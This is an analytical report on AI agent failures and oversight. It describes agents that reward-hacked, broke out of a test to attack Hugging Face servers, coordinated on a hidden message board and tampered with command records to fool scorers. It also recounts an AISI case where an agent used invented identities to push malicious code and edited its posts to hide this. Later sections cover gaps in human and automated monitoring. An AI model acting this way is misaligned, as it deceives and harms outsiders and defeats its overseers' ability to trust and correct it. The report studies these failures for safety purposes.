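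Early accounts gave a simpler motive. The Decoder, reporting on Hugging Face's own analysis, wrote that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. OpenAI also describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver, but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer. Hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

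The attack involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, and the agents' scores did not improve.

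OpenAI had an early warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to agents using an earlier message board during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI shut down the compromised service and rebuilt it, which erased the board. The company resumed testing on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new board. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20.

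Some agents also tampered with the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record of a command differ from what happened. All of these were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Still, human investigators rely on the same records, and METR could not rule out having missed subtler tampering.

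There are other reasons for caution about the details. The investigators could not question the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions and to a period that OpenAI defined. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and sometimes accepted the attacking agents' view of their own actions too readily. The number of messages is therefore more certain than the explanation of why the agents sent them.

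### How training rewarded shortcuts

OpenAI's developers call this behaviour reward hacking, which means earning the reward in training, or the score in a test, without doing the task as intended. They found earlier examples when they searched the main model's training records. In one, an agent had to recreate a software package by sending inputs to the original and observing the outputs. Instead, it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the code and received a high reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so the flawed task strengthened a general habit of reward hacking.

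OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this came from training in which agents had permission to work together.

The failure rate p also depended on how people had set up the agents. In the test runs, agents with more difficult tasks and a larger reasoning budget were more likely to join the board. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, and the tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. These preliminary experiments suggest that the same model can be far less dangerous in ordinary use, but also that changing the setup could undo much of the improvement.

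### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had a similar but much smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in which seven models made 122 attempts to find protected data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out to reach the internet. AISI also switched off the filters that block harmful cyber activity.

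In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 separate incidents.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI's staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

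The agents' only goal was to complete the test. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, or explicitly told them not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules, much as ExploitGym's impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Fixing impossible tasks should therefore reduce this behaviour but not eliminate it.

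### Whether the agent thought the people were real

One possible explanation is that Mythos 5 believed the whole internet was part of the test. Under Google DeepMind's definitions, its behaviour would then be closer to a mistake, because it resulted from missing information. This explanation also seems to fit four other incidents that Anthropic investigated. In those, the test's developers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setting had connected it to the real internet.

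It fits the AISI incident less well. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and examined the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so clearer information about what is real would not be enough to prevent those attacks. The researchers found similar results with models from other developers.

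A weakness of the experiment, and one that is hard to avoid, is that the targets really were simulated. A model might have reached the right conclusion for bad reasons, or detected signs that it did not mention. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a model could excuse any failure by stating that nothing was real. A false belief that the targets are simulated also makes monitoring harder, because the agent's written reasoning can look like an honest misunderstanding.

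Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is a separate investigation of the same runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree on why newer models behaved better. Developers may have trained them better, or the models may have detected that they were in a test, in which case the lower failure rate might not carry over to real work.

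AISI next tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, as described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Other language models simulated everything the agent could reach, so it could not affect real people. The researchers asked it only to complete a cyber test and again turned off the filters. Astra created fake identities and tried to plant malicious code in open-source projects, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Constantin (2026) reports the rate in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

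That result is worrying for a model that OpenAI released after the Hugging Face incident, although the filters in the public version should block some of these actions. Newer models also don't always behave better. The newer models in the Mythos 5 investigations behaved better than Mythos 5, but Astra behaved worse than its predecessors.

### Cheating in ordinary tests

The two incidents are extreme cases of something common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that an agent takes to reach its goal by a shortcut. AISI used a language model to search the records of its cyber tests for such actions, and found that every model had attempted them. The Decoder lists the rates:

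| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum estimates, because the search missed some cases. Common methods included looking for solutions online and attacking systems that were not part of the task. A faulty setting had made one test impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. Their security held, and an alarm alerted the staff.

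AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. A more capable model therefore need not cheat more often. But even if the rate stays at 10%, expected harm could rise, because more capable agents may find shortcuts that do more damage or are harder to detect.

When asked afterwards, models did not always admit to the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Many gave no sign of it in their written reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

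Cheating also makes it harder to measure what agents can do, because an evaluator who misses a shortcut may overestimate the agent's ability. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind its published results. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The accuracy of the time horizons in the previous section depends on how well evaluators exclude runs in which the agent cheated.

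### Exploiting a score in biology

Protein designers face the same problem when they search for better sequences by computer. They train a predictor, a program that learns from measured proteins to estimate how well an untested one should work. A second program, the optimiser, then changes the sequence in whatever way raises the predicted score. Scoring a million sequences can cost less than making a few hundred in a laboratory.

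The predictor is usually most accurate for proteins like those it was trained on. To find very high scores, the optimiser tends to move away from these proteins towards sequences for which the predictor is less reliable. If the predictor scores a certain pattern too highly, the optimiser will add more of that pattern, and the top-scoring sequence may not work at all. This is one likely reason for the high failure rates that Delley and colleagues report among top-ranked designs for target-binding proteins.

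Designers can limit how far the optimiser moves from measured proteins, or lower a sequence's score when several predictors disagree about it. The first method can rule out real improvements that lie far from those proteins. The second works poorly if the predictors learned from the same data and share the same error. Measuring some of the new designs in the laboratory is a better correction, because the predictor can learn where it was wrong.

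Laboratory measurements are proxies too. A screen for protein-binding molecules misled Google's system until it added controls. In such a screen, a molecule can score well because it sticks to the container or to almost any protein. A control without the target protein can expose the first problem, and a control with a different protein can expose the second. Repeating the original measurement would only reproduce the misleading score. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reports that its agents eventually found molecules that bind tightly to cancer-related proteins.

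Even a simple optimisation script can exploit a flaw in a predictor without understanding the flaw or breaking a rule. The agents on cyber tests went further, because they also tried to change how their work would be scored. The nearest case in the Ginkgo project was GPT-5's override of the fixed dose of buffer, but GPT-5 had much less room to interfere because it controlled only the contents of the wells. An agent that also chose the measurement and judged the result would have more opportunities to make a poor product look good.

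### Accidents or reward-seeking

Researchers disagree about how more capable agents will fail. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that models' behavior varied more between runs on longer tasks, and that larger models were less consistent than smaller ones in several experiments. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect capable AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. They don't think this makes reward hacking less of a concern, and argue that it makes research on badly specified goals relatively more important.

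Other work suggests that training can produce a more consistent wrong goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored.

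This is a more direct test than counting instances of cheating. The same action usually satisfies both the grader and the user, so the researchers separated the two to see which had more influence. The result shows that training can strengthen reward-seeking. But they studied a single run of an older model that had received no safety training, so it doesn't show how strong reward-seeking is in the models people use now.

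In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Van der Weij and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why such a trait might spread. A trick that works on one kind of task earns a reward only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn one on every task. They predict that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour the general strategy. If so, adding more kinds of tasks could make an agent more useful and also more inclined to seek reward. Experiments on large AI systems would have to confirm this prediction, which comes from a mathematical model of training.

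Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. The o3 experiment and the July incidents support his concern about gaming, but a takeover would require much more, including agents that people could not stop.

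Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measure. Suppose a model cheats on a task in 14% of runs, about the rate AISI found for GPT-5.4. If each cheating run counts as an error of 1 and every other run as 0, the formula for bias and variance gives

**0.14 = 0.14² + 0.14 × 0.86**

The first term on the right is bias squared, about 0.02, and the second is variance, about 0.12. So 86% of the error is variance, even though the agent may have pursued its shortcut competently every time it cheated. High variance therefore does not show that the failures were accidents.

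The forecasts conflict more clearly over long tasks. Hägele and colleagues expect longer work to make failures less coherent, but OpenAI found that a larger reasoning budget made its agents more likely to join the message board. METR counted 533 agents that were active on the board before the attack, and over 90% of them soon took part in it. That looks like pursuit of a shared goal, but it is weaker evidence than 533 separate cases would be, because most of the agents were copies of one model and were reading one another's messages.

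In other ways, the attack was disorganised. The agents disrupted one another's work and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Some refused to take part. One recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face and paused, but continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do that. METR's researchers think many agents joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Reward-seeking therefore explains how the cheating began better than how the attack spread, and neither forecast fully describes the incident.

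Independent slips and wrong targets call for different defences. A majority vote among agents helps against independent slips, such as one agent mistyping a line in a patch. It may not help when the agents share a wrong target, because they may all vote for the same shortcut, such as a patch that passes the test but leaves the fault in place. Every extra attempt also gives them another chance to find a flaw in the check.

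## What human reviewers catch, and why they catch less as agents do more

People do many of the checks on an agent's work, and they can miss most of the failures they are there to stop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. They stopped about one dangerous command in seven. The share of failures that people catch, c in the formula for expected harm, depends on when they look, how much they have to review and how often they find anything wrong.

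### Approving, monitoring and auditing

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, monitor a run while it is under way, or audit the work afterwards.

| Job | Can stop | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | A single action that looks wrong beforehand, even an irreversible one | Plausible errors, and harm from a series of innocent-looking actions |
| Monitoring a run | Harm that builds up over minutes or hours | Harm that takes seconds |
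| Auditing afterwards | Repeated faults, and silent failures that do their damage later | Anything that does its damage at once |

Only approval can prevent a loss that is immediate and permanent. The volunteer maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code during AISI's tests was acting as an approver. But an approver who sees one request at a time may not notice how several fit together. An agent could ask to copy a customer list into a folder in the morning and to share that folder with a supplier in the afternoon, and each request might look routine.

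Monitoring works only if the person can react before the damage is done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. The person also needs a working way to stop the agent. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent delete her emails and repeatedly told it to stop, but it deleted more than 200 before she could reach her computer and end the program. Finally, someone has to decide to stop the agent. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff had an alert about their agents' message board but let the run continue.

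An audit can find a silent failure before more people rely on the faulty system. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from Lovable, which makes an app-building tool, that wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so that it blocked authorized users and let everyone else in. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw.

Auditors usually check a sample of actions, so they are much more likely to find repeated faults than isolated ones. If they check a random 2% of actions and recognise every fault they see, they have a 2% chance of finding a fault that occurs once and about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of finding one that occurs 100 times.

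### Review capacity

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent takes 200 consequential actions a day, and a person spends 30 seconds approving each action:

**1,000 × 200 × 30 seconds = 6,000,000 seconds ≈ 1,667 hours a day**

At thirty seconds per action, a reviewer who worked for eight hours without a break could cover 960 actions, so the company would need about 208 full-time reviewers. Each agent would also spend at least 100 minutes a day waiting for answers. Thirty seconds is enough to read a short command but not to find out whether a patch works.

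If the company doubles the number of agents and hires no more reviewers, reviewers have 15 seconds for each action. Auditing a random 2% of the original 200,000 actions would take about four people, but nobody would look at the other 196,000.

Even with all 208 reviewers, the company might catch less over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems weakens the attention and judgement that oversight requires. They base this on decades of research into how people work with automated systems.

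### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, either by following its wrong advice or by assuming all is well when it raises no alarm. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, while those without it did so 97% of the time. Participants with the aid also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

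People who review agents face a similar temptation, because the agent usually gives a reason for its command. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. They also cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do. The developers also assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, an assumption that fails if the agent has rewritten the tests.

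Months of good performance can make people more complacent. Wang and colleagues cite the death of a driver who regularly used Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his final trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings.

### Loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Operators then get less of the practice that maintains their skills, while the unusual faults they still have to handle are harder than the routine work.

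Bainbridge's paper argues from research on industrial control, not from a single experiment. More direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so other changes could explain some of the drop.

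A security analyst who no longer investigates routine alerts may lose a feel for what normal activity looks like. Analysts who join after agents have taken over that work may never develop one. Reviewers could then catch a smaller share of agents' errors, even if the team has as many reviewers and gives them as much time as before.

### Rare faults

People also miss more faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had participants look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, having learned to give up the search sooner.

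The table applies these miss rates to 10,000 actions by an agent.

| Actions with a fault | Number of faults | Share missed | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

Cutting the failure rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, reduces the faults that get through only about fivefold. The better agent is still safer for the same amount of work, but if the company responds by giving it ten times as much work, 300 faults get through instead of 160. In the formula for expected harm, c therefore falls as p improves.

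### From laboratory tasks to agents

Looking for a hammer in a picture is much simpler than reviewing a patch. A reviewer can run the patch, consult a colleague or return to it later. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that participants often caught their own misses if they could correct their last answer. Some of the prevalence effect therefore comes from answering too fast, and a slower procedure could reduce it.

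The effect also appears among specialists doing their normal work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases of breast cancer to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists later reviewed the same cases in a set where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. Expertise and high stakes did not remove the effect, at least for medical images.

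Anthropic's test more closely resembles the job of approving an agent's actions. Its research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

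Automation bias and the prevalence effect would produce this pattern, but the test does not separate them from boredom. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than a real developer would. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. Still, the commands were meant to be obvious, and these objections do not explain the full gap between 13.6% and a safe catch rate.

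Reviewers do better when they have more time and know their job is to find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, participants used the agent to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed a price it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

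The researchers then tried different summaries of the agent's finished work. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Many accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. However, each summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

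For the last study, the researchers built a display around the checklist and linked each item to the evidence for it. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the new display, the same as with the old one. The new display cut the average time needed to find an error from 271 seconds to 230. It also made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with confidence rated at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old display.

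These are small studies, but they suggest that clearer explanations alone won't raise the catch rate much. Conditions also favoured the reviewers, because half the answers were wrong, far more than a useful agent would produce, and participants spent nearly four minutes on each. At four minutes per action, the company with 1,000 agents would need about 1,667 reviewers instead of 208.

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger case about attention than about lasting loss of skill, because agents have not been in wide use for long and much of the research the paper cites on skill concerns chatbots or older forms of automation. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could teach later models that bad actions are acceptable, since developers commonly train models on people's feedback.

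### How failures change with autonomy

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases to see how failures change as agents do more between human steps. They classed 453 as low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the system took the lead. They use "agent" broadly, so many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots and voice assistants.

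The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, such as errors that nobody notices and failed attempts to stop the agent. All 12 occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. At low autonomy, the failure was usually a bad output that somebody could still reject. For example, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. At high autonomy, the agent had often changed something before anyone saw a problem, so correcting the error required undoing the change.

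In 60 incidents, people had evidence of a problem but no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these occurred at high autonomy. That fits the idea that monitoring becomes less useful as runs get faster and longer. But the databases contain failures that became public, so the counts do not show how common each kind of failure is. They also leave out most of the failures that a reviewer stopped in time, so they cannot be used to calculate a catch rate.

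An agent can also bypass an approval step that nobody chose to remove. Amazon normally required two people to sign off on changes to its live cloud systems. When an engineer assigned the company's Kiro agent to fix a bug, the agent inherited that engineer's elevated access and bypassed the sign-off, so c for that action was zero. It deleted and recreated part of the system, and a service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

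### Work that nobody reviews

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a rival coding agent, report that people stop reading carefully after enough requests. Both companies have a reason to emphasise the problem, because people find their products more useful with fewer interruptions.

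A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, yet it stops most dangerous ones in tests. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to disagree with it, although many of those rejections may be about what they want built rather than safety. The planted commands are much better evidence, because the right answer was known.

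Many users avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had given its Codex agent standing permission to run any command beginning with "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so this permission covers almost anything.

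Review of finished work is patchy too. Amplifying, which tracks agents' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, examined 230 code changes that agents had proposed and projects had accepted, mostly in May 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no recorded human reviewer. The sample is small, and people may have read some of the changes without leaving a formal review.

AI companies do not monitor all of their own agents' work either. METR estimated that about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If failures are spread evenly, monitoring that covers 75% of the traffic can catch at most 75% of them. The real share will be lower, because a person or program may not recognise every failure in the eligible traffic.

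### Automated reviewers

Developers increasingly have software do the reviewing. Laboratories use validation software to reject designs that their robots cannot run. For coding agents, the reviewer is usually another language model, which checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user wanted it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. The agent took 9,280 inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do limited damage. The automated reviewer examined the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask a person about the other three. If the 200,000 daily actions in the earlier example were like these 720, about 830 would reach a person, so each day's review would need roughly one reviewer instead of 208.

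Automated reviewers also catch more than most people do. Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%) and did not get worse during long sessions. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. It also caught 99.3% of attacks, across three types, that hide instructions in a web page or file to take control of the agent.

Data from real use gives these test results some support. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, though, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

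An automated reviewer may fail on the same actions that the agent gets wrong. In an earlier post, Anthropic reported testing the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It might, for instance, treat a request to "clean up" a code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The agent had probably misread its instructions in the same way.

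Shared blind spots limit what extra reviewers can add, just as they limit majority votes among agents. If two reviewers each catch 90% of failures and their misses are independent, together they catch 99%. If both always miss the same 5% of failures and their other misses are independent, together they catch just under 95%.

People can also miss the same attacks that software misses. The testers caught only six, or about 5%, of the 116 planted commands that Anthropic's automated check missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Having a tester review what the check let through would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

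Developers can make an AI reviewer less dependent on the agent it reviews. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that a persuasive but wrong argument cannot influence it. But the reviewer then sometimes lacks context, such as whether the agent found a file name or made it up. A reviewer from a different developer might have different blind spots, but models often learn from similar data, so someone would have to measure how much their blind spots overlap.

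Deliberate evasion is harder to catch. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve its check. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer does not defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

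Both companies also limit repeated attempts. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This gives the user a warning that the testers lacked, but the user gets no warning when the check allows a single dangerous action. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

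## How much damage one uncaught failure can do

Most uncaught failures do little damage. The two flawed plates in the Ginkgo project, for example, wasted some chemicals and machine time. But a few failures in computing and biology have cost billions of dollars or made thousands of people ill, and the worst of them happened without AI agents. Agents already act fast enough to cause losses on that scale, though so far they have seldom been able to affect enough systems or people to do so.

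### The four components of a loss

The average loss from an uncaught failure, L in the formula for expected harm, has four components:

- **Reach:** the number of systems or people the failure can affect.
- **Speed:** how quickly it spreads to them.
- **Delay:** how long it takes people to discover the failure and stop it.
- **Reversibility:** how much of the damage people can undo, and at what cost.

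If a failure spreads at a steady rate, a simple formula connects them:

**loss = min(R, s × d) × (u + v)**

R is the largest number of systems the failure can reach, s is the number it reaches per hour, and d is the delay in hours. For each affected system, u is the cost of restoring it and v is the permanent loss.

Suppose an agent sends a faulty update to a company's 10,000 computers at 1,000 an hour, and staff stop it after two hours. The update disables 2,000 computers, and if each costs $50 to restore, the company loses $100,000. If the agent instead sends the update to every computer at once, all 10,000 fail and the company loses $500,000, however quickly staff notice. If each of those computers also loses $1,000 worth of work that has no backup, the total loss is $10.5 million.

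### Three computer failures without AI agents

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He wanted to expose weak security without slowing the computers down. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked it by making their computers always report that they did, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response.

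Morris underestimated how often the worm would check a computer for an existing copy. After 700 checks, a computer would have about 100 extra copies. Many computers slowed to a halt or crashed. A trial on a small, isolated network would probably have revealed the mistake. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was too clogged for the message to arrive in time. Morris committed a crime by releasing the worm, but the overload was an error because he had tried to prevent it.

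Press accounts put the number of computers infected by the 1988 Morris worm at about 6,000, a tenth of those on the internet. GAO (1989), the US Congress's auditor, also cites a Harvard researcher's estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 infected computers and losses of $100,000 to $10 million. Most sites had removed the worm within two days, and it destroyed no files. Experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it erase files, so the loss could have been far greater even if the worm had spread no further or faster.

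The NotPetya malware, released in June 2017, destroyed data. This was misuse, since Russian military intelligence built it to damage organisations in Ukraine. But it spread far beyond them, entering through tax software that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used and moving from there into the networks of multinational companies. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

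The Danish shipping company Maersk had the tax software on one computer in Odesa. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) recounts that Maersk's IT managers had warned that its network lacked internal barriers, and that staff had planned and budgeted for a redesign that never happened. Dark Reading quotes Maersk's security chief as saying that most of the damage was done within seven minutes. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network. The attack paralysed 17 of the company's 76 ports. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months. The company put its costs at $250 million to $300 million.

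*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight large listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, with reported losses totaling about $1.8 billion. It estimates that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, mostly where they had few other suppliers. A company that counts only its own costs can therefore underestimate L several times over.

The third failure was an ordinary mistake by a security company. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a file defining the suspicious activity its software should look for. The file required the software to examine 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

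CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists the checks that missed the fault. In earlier tests, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never needed the value. An automated validator examined the new file, but it was also designed for 21 values. A staged release would have limited the crash to a small group of computers, but CrowdStrike did not use one.

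CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled "millions of Windows devices", according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024). Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then the affected computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of the computers running CrowdStrike's software were back online by July 29. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, even though the file did not erase data.

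### Two vaccine failures without AI agents

In April 1955, the US government licensed the first polio vaccine, which was supposed to contain only killed virus. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live virus, which the safety tests could not reliably detect in small amounts. Cutter had found live virus in other batches and discarded them, but the rules did not require the company to tell the government, so the government missed a sign that the process was unreliable.

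Testing a sample from a batch can easily miss a rare fault. If one dose in 1,000 is contaminated, a test of 100 random doses has about a 90% chance of missing the contamination.

More than 200,000 children received Cutter's defective polio vaccine. It caused about 40,000 cases of polio. Most were mild, but about 200 people were paralysed and 10 died. Cutter withdrew the vaccine about two weeks after it was licensed, and the government paused the vaccination programme until it had introduced stricter tests. The recall prevented more injections, but some vaccinated children had already passed the virus to relatives and neighbours.

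The Lanzhou leak began with a more routine lapse. In July and August 2019, an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant to treat its waste gas. The bacteria that cause brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock, survived in the gas and drifted over the neighbourhood. Somebody could have caught the lapse by checking the expiry date or testing the gas.

Nobody discovered the leak until late November, when people at a nearby veterinary institute tested positive. By the end of 2020, more than 10,000 people had. The authorities reported no deaths, and antibiotics usually cure the disease, but it can cause long-lasting pain and fatigue. The disease rarely passes between people, so the number of infections stopped growing once the factory stopped releasing the bacteria.

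| Failure | Reach | Delay before people stopped the source or cut it off | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Up to about 6,000 computers | About two days at most sites | Nearly everything except lost time |
| NotPetya | Companies worldwide | About two hours at Maersk | Systems they could rebuild, and data with a surviving copy |
| CrowdStrike update | About 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes | Nearly everything except lost time |
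| Cutter vaccine | More than 200,000 children, and their contacts | About two weeks | Future injections, but not infections |
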